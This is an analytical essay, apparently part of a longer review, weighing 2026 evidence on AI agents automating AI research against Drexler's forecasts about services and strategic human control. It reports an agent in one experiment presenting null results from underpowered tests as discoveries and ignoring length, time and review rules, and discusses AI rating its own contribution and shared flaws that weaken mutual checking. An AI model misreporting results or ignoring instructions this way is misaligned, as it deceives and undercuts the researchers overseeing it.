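Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Their standard database, O*NET, covers about 1,000 American jobs, but its tasks for computer scientists are so broad that the first includes nearly anything a researcher does. In June 2026 Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, proposed a finer list in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_. The list divides research at a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

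In the earlier example, a laboratory wants its training method to reach the same accuracy with less computation. Somebody has to decide whether this is worth doing and how many processors to use, and somebody then has to design the change and specify the engineering. Building means writing the code and assembling the data. Running means launching the training runs, watching them for trouble and keeping the hardware working. Analysis means checking whether the saving is real, and somebody then has to report the result to the people who will decide what happens next.

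Epoch AI also rated how much of each task current AI does, on a scale that Anthropic later adopted.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
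| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Globaia, a website that charts these ratings by task, lists writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code among the tasks that AI already leads. Choosing what to work on, deciding what ships and allocating computing power are all at level 1. No task is at level 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's best guesses about usual practice, not measurements, but levels 4 and 1 are far enough apart that considerable error would not erase the difference.

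In its September post, OpenAI used the six phases to sort the tokens, or short pieces of text, that its own coding agents produced. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the dominant category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote.

That last finding is weak evidence that people keep strategic authority, because tokens are a poor measure of authority. An instruction to drop one project and give its processors to another fits in twenty words, while an agent looking for a bug may write thousands of lines. Planning would therefore take up a small fraction of the tokens even if agents did all of it. Statements from people who see the decisions are better evidence. iXBT reported that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its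 latest models, and the company maintains that people set its priorities, though both statements come from inside OpenAI.

AI agents took on coding before other research tasks, as researchers had expected. In 2024, participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* unanimously predicted that automation over the next five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Drexler's section 10.4 implies much the same order, though less specifically.

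### Agent-workdays and interventions

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been below one until June. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday and includes sessions that run in parallel, so a researcher who runs four agents for six hours adds three agent-workdays.

Kahn described OpenAI's figure in Fortune as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. The figure measures effort, and output may be much lower or higher. An agent that spends the night repeating a failed repair adds as much to the total as one that finds the fault. But agents write code faster than people, so an hour of a successful agent's time may replace several hours of a person's.

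The average also hides large differences between researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A minority of heavy users may therefore account for most of the agents' work. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its figures cover most but not all of their use of agents.

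The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but researchers' computing power grew considerably over the same period, which by itself would let them run more experiments. OpenAI notes this and doesn't try to separate the two causes.

At OpenAI, AI has largely taken over the task of helping colleagues with broken infrastructure while the research itself has continued, which is the sort of change Drexler predicted. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team gave up its sessions and spent the time improving other systems. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up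 the traffic.

Agents need more help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. In over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person stepped in at least once to correct or redirect the agent. Kahn mistook these estimates of human time for the time the agents spent, which could have been much shorter or longer.

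A simple count of interventions doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from a rescue, and the figure excludes tasks at which agents failed. Still, it implies that agents completed a substantial minority of these successful tasks without intervention, and each was a task that would take a skilled person half a day or more. OpenAI left out every task whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. These probably include many open-ended tasks, where even the person who asked may not know whether the answer is right, so the success rates cover the part of research that is easiest to check.

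Drexler foresaw people describing a task beforehand and evaluating the result afterwards. Correcting an agent halfway through is more hands-on, and closer to how an engineer supervises a new colleague. The AI intern evidently needs human direction during the work as well as before it.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its model, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Globaia reports that it covers 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, with each rated monthly on Epoch AI's scale.

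The share of Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models.

On Epoch AI's scale, a system leads a task when it does most of the work after a person makes a high-level request, and a person still supervises and approves the result. Claude can therefore lead a task without choosing where the research goes, although "leads" and "drives" both suggest that it does. A researcher who asks for a new evaluation, corrects the first version and accepts the second still controls the task in the ordinary sense. In Drexler's terms, Claude has performed a service for a client. The rise to 26% is therefore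 evidence for claim 1, and a rise to 80% would be too, as long as people still made the requests.

Level 5 is the first level of the index at which AI would set the direction of research. Mint describes it as a system that identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys the solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level. The work Claude leads and the work on which it "collaborates" together made up more than 90% of the total in August, but nearly two-thirds of the work was still normally done under close human direction. A year earlier, AI only assisted with most of the work.

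The monthly rise probably looks more abrupt than the underlying change. A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in April, a modest improvement in the model could have raised many of them to level 4 in May. Later, the share could hardly move even while Claude became much better at tasks it already led.

Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which is a concern because the model was judging its own contribution. The company compared them with ratings by its staff. Globaia reports that Claude's rating matched a staff member's exactly 59% of the time and was within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude was thus no less consistent than the staff. But "collaborates" and "leads" are only one level apart, so agreement to within one level does little to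 confirm the 26%. The staff's disagreement with each other is a more serious problem, because it suggests that the boundary is unclear even to the people who do the work.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because a rater that consistently scores too high would inflate both the February and August figures. Nobody can yet compare the index with another laboratory's, since OpenAI sorted tokens by phase while Anthropic rated tasks by level of automation.

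### From more code to faster research

If agents do so much of the work, research should go faster, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June. It says public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up its own development, and offers evidence from inside the company instead. One benchmark it discusses, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce findings, but CORE-Bench does not test whether a model can choose a research question, because the published paper already supplies one.

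Claude was by then writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, and contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated the effect on research by applying several standard economic models and assuming that each new line was as useful as the old ones. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the estimate depends heavily on his assumption, which may not hold because agents can produce long-winded code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

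More code doesn't bring a proportionate increase in research because the rest of the job takes time too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company recognised as a case of Amdahl's law. If coding is a fraction *p* of the work and agents make it *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding fills half of a researcher's week and agents make it ten times faster, the week's work takes 0.55 of a week, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the pace would only double until agents took over other parts of the job.

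Some of that "something else" is judgement, and a result in the June paper should make a defender of claim 1 cautious about it. According to gentic.news's summary, Anthropic compared the next step a model would have taken in a research session with the step a person chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These choices were made within projects that somebody had already started, which is very different from deciding which project deserves a thousand processors. Still, it is no longer safe to say in general that people have better judgement, and Anthropic limits the human advantage to choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

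Anthropic's staff report very large productivity gains from AI, but their estimates deserve little weight. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, gave them about four times their normal output. By October, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about twelve times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

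Estimates of how much AI speeds up the laboratory's overall work are far lower. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called a factor above two plausible. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

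METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, arrived at a somewhat higher estimate. It found that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible and estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Globaia reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project combine the doubling and the 80% share to get a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR's central figures are thus compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not by itself doubled the pace, but the upper end of METR's range is not.

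The benchmark trend behind the estimate depends on which models one includes. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR had access to models that Anthropic had not released. When METR added other companies' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. This figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was only catching up in 2025, or too low if its rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests.

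METR's interviews bear more directly on claim 1 than the speed does. Staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by helping people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a small part so far, with some signs that this will soon grow. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

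Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking which research tasks produced the speed-up, and a test of claim 1 would need that information.

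### Research with and without a score

Usage figures cover only the tasks people choose to give to agents, but an experiment can show what happens when people hand over a whole research project, including the parts they normally do themselves.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agent received only the central research question of each paper and had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using Claude, further credit for running experiments, its own computer and full web access, but it could not look up the findings because they were not yet public. The original authors, who had spent months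 on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all of the engineering without human help. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The best score either paper received was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the one on personas.

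In both projects the agent proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, so a lack of ideas was not its main problem. It then tested them on small datasets that it had put together by hand or generated artificially. These tests were too weak to detect an effect if there was one, but when the agent found none, it presented the absence as a discovery. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

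Agents have done much better on research with a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues survey several such experiments. In one, by Wen and colleagues (2026), a group of agents looked for ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. Alignment researchers study this problem because people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the resulting model's performance and beat a limited human baseline. In another experiment, by the company Prime Intellect, agents searched for ways to train a small language model faster and also beat the human baseline. OpenAI has announced that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

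A measurable target helps agents do research, though it may not fully separate the tasks they can do from those they can't. With a score, an agent learns after every trial whether it has come closer, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep those that help. A poor choice of change wastes only some computing time. In an open-ended project, a poor choice of dataset on the first day can ruin everything that follows, and the agent has no score by which to detect the mistake.

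The details of the failed projects complicate this explanation. The agent did get feedback, because its instructions told it to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, its own review process never recommended acceptance, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agent responded by adding caveats to its existing findings. It had a measure of success and evidence that it was failing, but small changes could not improve its results on that measure, because it needed to discard the experiments and start again.

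The agent also failed in ways that vague goals don't explain. It broke strict limits on the paper's length, which is easy to measure. It ignored rules on how much time to spend exploring and how often to seek reviews, and it managed its time and budget badly even though it could check its spending. These are weaknesses in following instructions over several days, and they could spoil even a project with a clear score if it lasted long enough.

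The standard of success also differed. Beating a human baseline on one measure is easier than satisfying an expert who has thought about the question for months, and six days is a short time for a conference paper. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but they describe the papers as unambiguously poor, and a breach of the length limit doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. Selective publication may also exaggerate the contrast, because a company has little reason to announce that its agents failed to beat a baseline.

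Two papers is also a small sample, and the same model attempted both. To check whether Opus 4.8 or the software around it was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Nearly all of the same failures recurred, so they are probably not specific to one system. We can't tell from this how the stronger models released since then would do.

Some open-ended work by AI has passed peer review. One of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a paper by another system, Zochi, was accepted at a main conference after some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give such successes little weight, for good reason. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only those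 that are accepted.

A measurable target therefore probably explains a good part of the difference, but the experiments can't establish how much because they also differed in length, subject, standard and judge. A better test would give the same agents the same research question twice, once with a score and once without, under the same budget. For now, the safest conclusion is that agents can do the engineering in both settings and fail most clearly at deciding what counts as a good answer and when to start over.

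### How well claim 1 has held up

Automation has gone task by task, as Drexler expected, with less capable systems taking over parts of research before any system took over all of it. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and have taken over much of the technical support at OpenAI. People still choose projects and allocate processors, with a little help from agents. They have also shifted from implementing to describing tasks and checking results, as Drexler forecast, though they steer the work along the way more than he described.

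People may not do the checking for long. Epoch AI already rates code review as a task that AI leads, although Anthropic reported in June that human review was the constraint. Drexler forecasts that people will move from technical work to evaluation. If agents take over evaluation too, people would be left with setting goals and approving results. That would still fit his account of strategic authority, but the authority would be harder to exercise. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, and nobody can weigh the reasons for everything they do.

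Drexler's prediction that research would keep its structure is harder to assess. Epoch AI based its six phases on how people work now, and concedes that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which the list would miss. OpenAI can sort an agent's tokens into "build" and "analyse" even if the agent did both in one continuous session. The phases remain useful for describing the work, but the fact that people can still apply them isn't strong evidence that the work comes in separate steps.

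People have visibly used their authority over strategy. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, after early evidence that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so the decision redirected the research more than it slowed it. Even so, managers chose to set back a project in the short term while competing with other laboratories. This is consistent with Drexler's view that competition would not force leaders to give up such choices.

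Nearly all of these usage figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the agents. Both have reasons to make the agents sound productive to customers and investors, and to assure governments that people remain in charge. METR is independent but worked from Anthropic's data, and it disagrees with the company about what the data imply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

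The small experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is therefore the best independent support for the laboratories' account. Nobody running it had an interest in claiming that people were still needed, and the agents failed at the same tasks that OpenAI and Anthropic say they leave to people. Claim 1 is largely right for the period up to autumn 2026, but the evidence about who writes the code is much stronger than the evidence about who decides what the code is for.

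## Is the work done by one general system or by many specialised ones?

People and machines divide AI research roughly as Drexler expected, but that doesn't show what kind of system does the machines' share. Claim 3 is that many substantially distinct systems will do it, each with its own job. Claim 4 is that the system that develops AI will stay separate from the AI it develops. Testing either claim requires looking at how developers put the systems together, because usage figures count an hour of agent time the same way whether a specialist or a generalist did the work.

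Developers can make a specialised component by training a model for one job, which gives it different weights from the models around it. They can also instruct a general model to do one job without changing its weights, or write ordinary software, such as a database, that does only one job. Drexler would count any of these as a service, since section I.5 starts from a desired behaviour and treats its implementation as a separate matter. But specialising a model through instructions alone matches only part of his prediction, since he also expected separate training.

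### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. Google DeepMind (2025) said it could develop whole codebases, whereas an earlier system had found single functions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in enough detail to distinguish its parts.

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example uses AlphaEvolve to look for its cheaper training method. An engineer supplies the current code and marks the blocks that may change. The engineer also writes an evaluation function, which trains a small model with any version of the code it receives and returns scores for accuracy and for computation saved. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

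1. A program called the prompt sampler takes earlier versions of the code from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change, usually as pieces of old code with their replacements.
3. An evaluator runs the changed code and scores it. The engineer can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that bad versions fail early and cheaply.
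4. The database stores the new version, and promising versions go into later prompts.

The language models are the only general part of this cycle. Novikov and colleagues used two of Google's Gemini models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The two differ in speed and ability, but neither specialises in a particular subject. AlphaEvolve also accepts custom models, so the researchers could have used one trained for the purpose.

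The rest is ordinary software, though some of it is sophisticated. A search that always continued from the highest-scoring program would soon produce hundreds of versions of one idea, so the database borrows from two older methods. One of them, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. The other keeps several populations that evolve separately.

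The same Gemini model can write code, grade it and write instructions, depending on the prompt. If the engineer wants simple code but can't define simplicity in a formula, a separate call to a language model can grade the code's simplicity. A model can also suggest additions to the instructions in its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, was closer to what Drexler had in mind. It used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. It needed millions of proposals to develop one function of ten or twenty lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, works on hundreds of lines, and does better as the underlying model improves. Improving Gemini therefore improves every application of AlphaEvolve, which gives Google a strong reason to spend money on the general model.

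### A generalist that builds specialists

Matrix multiplication allows a fairly direct comparison between AlphaEvolve and a specialist. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so using his method once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. Larger matrices split into blocks in the same way, and the reduction grows with their size.

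An earlier, more specialised AI system had already used reinforcement learning to search for methods of multiplying matrices. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications. The specialised system had found one that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 0 and 1 are the only numbers.

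This is evidence against Drexler's expectation that specialised systems would do the work, but it is weaker than it seems. The specialised system was older, so some of AlphaEvolve's advantage may come from general progress in AI. People also gave AlphaEvolve a standard search algorithm to start from, and for some sizes the results improved when the researchers added their own ideas.

Gemini rewrote a program that searches for such methods, and that program found the 48-step method, rather than Gemini working it out directly. In fifteen successive changes, AlphaEvolve altered how the search starts, added random noise to help it explore, and added a penalty that pushes the answers towards whole and half numbers. The finished program is good at taking apart this kind of mathematical object but has no other use.

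AlphaEvolve divided the labour further when it worked on open mathematical problems that involved constructing objects, such as dense packings of shapes. It evolved search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start and later ones at refining a nearly finished answer, though the researchers had not planned these stages. Drexler argues in section 38 that systems with broad abilities coordinate narrower ones. Here a general model produced the narrow ones as it needed them, but they were pieces of code that it could easily write and discard, whereas Drexler expected separately trained systems.

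People supply much of the remaining specialisation. In *AlphaEvolve*'s summary of the design, the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user likewise typically provides the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses the system to optimise, for Google's AI chips, a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. A programmer first has to supply expert instructions, some example code and a scoring program.

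*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that subject experts spent many months refining what they asked for. They had to discover constraints that were hidden at the start and scoring methods that would guide the search towards valid solutions. An AlphaEvolve project thus combines a general model with a specialist's understanding of one problem, which so far has come from a person.

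Google now also sells the general part of AlphaEvolve separately. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the service's components as a configurable mixture of language models, the program database, the prompt sampler and software to connect them, but not the evaluator. In section I.4, Drexler cited cloud companies that promoted "AI as a service" as a sign of where the technology was going, and AlphaEvolve is a clear case of a research tool that became such a service.

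### Biomedical research as a test case

AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. That rules out most of biomedical research, the example Drexler uses in section 28. He notes that developing even one diagnostic test or treatment draws on many kinds of competence, and that managers must also compare rival proposals on their merits and the burdens they place on people. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers handing this field to a generic system as a single task.

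Google introduced its AI co-scientist in 2025 for this kind of research. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and a third compares them in pairs to rank them. Other agents revise the strongest hypotheses, which people then test in a laboratory. Ordinary software assigns the work and keeps the rankings. The agents all run on Gemini but have different instructions.

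The co-scientist divides roles much as Drexler described. In section 28.6 he recommends having AI systems examine plans proposed by other AI systems, and he expects this arrangement of "proposers and critics" to keep working as the systems become far more capable. The co-scientist also covers only a small part of biomedical research. Drexler's list of roles in section 28.2 includes carrying out experiments, allocating resources, treating patients and regulating all of this work, none of which the co-scientist does.

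The co-scientist did use a generic system, however. Drexler expected that nobody would treat the research as one task and that nobody would give it to one generic system. He seems to have thought that these went together, because a field with many different tasks would need many different systems. The co-scientist shows that developers can divide the tasks finely and still give them all to the same model.

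It is harder to say how much dividing the work into roles contributes. Finding out would require giving the same model the same goal and the same amount of computation without any roles, and comparing the hypotheses. If they were equally good, the roles would mainly be a convenient way for engineers to organise the prompts. If the hypotheses produced without roles were much worse, Drexler would be right that the structure of the work matters, even though he was wrong to expect specialised systems to fill the roles.

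Anthropic's multi-agent research system, also from 2025, divides work more by subquestion than by role. A lead agent breaks a question into parts, sends other agents to search for information on each part at the same time, and combines what they find. When Anthropic first described the system, the lead agent was a larger Claude model and the search agents were smaller ones. The lead agent fits Drexler's remark in section I.5 of the 2019 report that some providers offer the service of "aggregating and coordinating other service providers".

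The searching agents are specialists only for the length of a job. An agent can switch from reading about chip factories to reading about Roman law with only a change of instructions. Dividing the work can still help, because a model can take in only so much text at once, and several agents can read more than one can. But this is like hiring five identical assistants to read five piles of documents, whereas Drexler's arguments about depth of training concern workers with different training, such as a chemist, a statistician and a lawyer.

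| | AlphaEvolve | AI co-scientist | Anthropic's research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two general Gemini models of different speed and ability | General Gemini models | General Claude models, a larger one leading smaller ones |
| Specialised by instructions | Proposing changes; sometimes grading code or suggesting prompts | Proposing, criticising, comparing and revising hypotheses | Leading, and searching for one part of the answer |
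| Ordinary software | Prompt sampler, evaluator, database, controller | Assignment of work, record of rankings | Search tools, passing of messages |
| Supplied by people | The problem, starting code and evaluation function | The research goal and the laboratory tests | The question |

The table has no row for models trained for their role because none of the three designs depends on one, though three designs are a small sample. Developers use separately trained networks for tasks such as predicting protein shapes, and a research agent can use these networks as tools. They fit claim 3 well, but other systems do the proposing, programming and criticising in these designs.

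### Why train one system for many tasks?

A *foundation model*, such as Gemini or Claude, is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The 2019 report does not discuss foundation models, and some of Drexler's readers argued in 2023 that this was its main omission. They had taken the services model to mean that developers would train a new system from scratch for each task, using as little computation as the task required. That approach was reasonable when training took little computation, but it is very wasteful when a system needs an enormous amount of training before it performs adequately at anything.

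Training a separate system for each task can cost far more than adapting one foundation model. Let *C* be the cost of training a system from scratch for one task, *F* the cost of a foundation model, and *a* the cost of adapting it to one task. For *n* tasks, separate systems cost *nC* and the adapted foundation model costs *F* + *na*, so the foundation model is cheaper once *n* exceeds *F*/(*C* − *a*). In an invented example from the 2023 discussion, *C* is $1 trillion, *F* is $999 billion and *a* is $1 billion. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks separate systems cost $10 trillion and the adapted foundation model costs just over $1 trillion.

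The figures are deliberately extreme, but the argument requires only that most of what a system has to learn is useful for many tasks and that adapting it to each task is cheap. Drexler accepted something close to the first condition in section 21, where he says that a translation system could benefit from knowing chemistry and history. He did not ask who would pay to teach the same subjects to every other service.

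Drexler came close to describing a foundation model in Section 30, which describes a compact "learning kernel", a general learning system that developers could expand into many different products. Foundation models follow the same economic pattern, with one general core and many uses. But they are useful because they contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, whereas Drexler wanted the kernel to contain as little as possible so that it would have no material for dangerous plans.

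Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had imagined specialised services being provided by specialised systems, whereas language models let one general technology provide many of them. But he argued that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a general model to a task through further training, feedback on its answers or just a prompt, and the result can be cheaper and more reliable than the unmodified model.

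The reply is correct but limited. It explains why Google could fill all the roles in the co-scientist without training a critic from scratch, but it counts very different things as specialisation. Further training changes the weights and can produce a system that is distinct in the sense of section 3.6, whereas a prompt leaves the model unchanged and the next prompt can undo its effect. The three designs rely mainly on prompts, the weakest kind of specialisation on Drexler's list. The reply also came four years after the forecast, so it shows that his model can accommodate foundation models, but not that he predicted them.

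Running costs are a better argument for specialists. A small model that does one job is usually cheaper to run than a large general one. If the specialist costs *a* to make and saves *s* per use, it pays for itself after *a*/*s* uses. A translation service that handles billions of sentences reaches that number even if it saves very little on each. But an agent that has to find out why one training run became unstable may never do the same job again, so a specialist built for that job may not recover its cost.

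Drexler's reasoning about economy, which he illustrated with translation and self-driving cars, may hold for services that repeat one task but fail for research, where the tasks keep changing. Coding is the part of AI research that laboratories repeat most often, so specialised systems should appear there first. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, however, even the coding ran on general models. A laboratory would also have to replace each specialised system whenever a better foundation model came out, which would leave less time to recover the cost of building it.

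The objection has less bearing on who owns the systems. In section 34, Drexler says that automated research is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, and that centralisation would not by itself change the structure of the research. Foundation models concentrate development in the few companies that can afford to train them, which is consistent with Drexler's account, though some readers took it as further evidence against the services model.

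### Are many copies one system?

If all the agents in a laboratory are copies of one model, it is unclear whether they count as one system or many. Two of Drexler's readers argued about this in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. One, a critic, thought AI was moving away from a collection of services and towards a single unified entity. The other had raised the foundation-model objection but still credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs when others had expected one huge system acting as a unit.

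The critic said that nobody had ever disputed the copying, since people who feared a single powerful agent had always assumed that it could copy itself. For the critic, the important question was whether the copies behaved like a society or like one agent. The critic gave four reasons for thinking they were closer to one agent: they had the same values, they had the same memories, they had no internal factions or power struggles, and they were not modular.

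The other reader agreed that identical copies were a significant point against Drexler's model, but denied that the copies acted as one, because a copy's values depended partly on its prompt. Nobody had yet watched large groups of copies coordinate, so the absence of factions was weak evidence of unity, and the critic accepted that the copies had had little to fight over. On modularity, a human assistant can do almost anything, yet firms still divide work into separate jobs.

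In research systems built since then, the agents do share what they learned in training. If Gemini has learned something false about a protein, the agent that proposes a hypothesis and the agent that criticises it will probably both have the same error. This weakens a safeguard that Drexler relies on in section 33.5, where developers have diverse AI systems of similar ability check one another. He expected the checks to work because the systems would differ. A laboratory can restore some of that difference by using a rival company's model as the critic, and the 2023 discussion included a similar suggestion.

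The copies of Gemini used in an AlphaEvolve run have the same training, but they share information about the work only through channels that someone has built. Each call receives only what the prompt sampler gives it. The record of what has been tried is in a database, which engineers can read, copy or partly delete. Because the copies depend on records that others select and control, they do not seem to form a very unified agent.

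Agents also come into conflict, although developers build this in deliberately. The co-scientist's critic agent is told to find fault. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues never accepted the agent's papers. Such disagreement is useful, but it is very different from the factions the critic had in mind, because the agents gain nothing for themselves by winning.

The critic was right that the model inside these systems is not modular in the way Drexler imagined. Developers can't extract Gemini's knowledge of chemistry and sell it as a separate service. But the systems around the model are modular, since an engineer can replace the evaluator in AlphaEvolve, or swap Gemini for another model, without changing anything else.

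Whether the copies count as one entity therefore depends on the risk being considered. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy, so for shared mistakes they are close to being one system. They are not one system by default when the concern is coordinated action, which also requires a common aim and a way to communicate. Claim 3 is about differentiation, so identical weights count against it whether or not the copies ever act together.

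Claim 3 was partly right, but on balance the evidence is against it. Drexler was right about how the work would be organised, with separate roles, critics, coordinators and a good deal of ordinary software around the models. He was wrong to expect specialised systems to fill those roles, and this was not a minor detail of his forecast, since he had argued for it. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested used one general model for every stage of a research project. It did some stages badly, but nobody has shown that a set of separately trained specialists would have done better for the same money.

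### A model that helps to train its successor

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues report that the system sped up the training of the language model it runs on, a result that at first looks like the self-improving machine of the older literature. It did so by improving the low-level code that multiplies matrices, an operation that training repeats an immense number of times.

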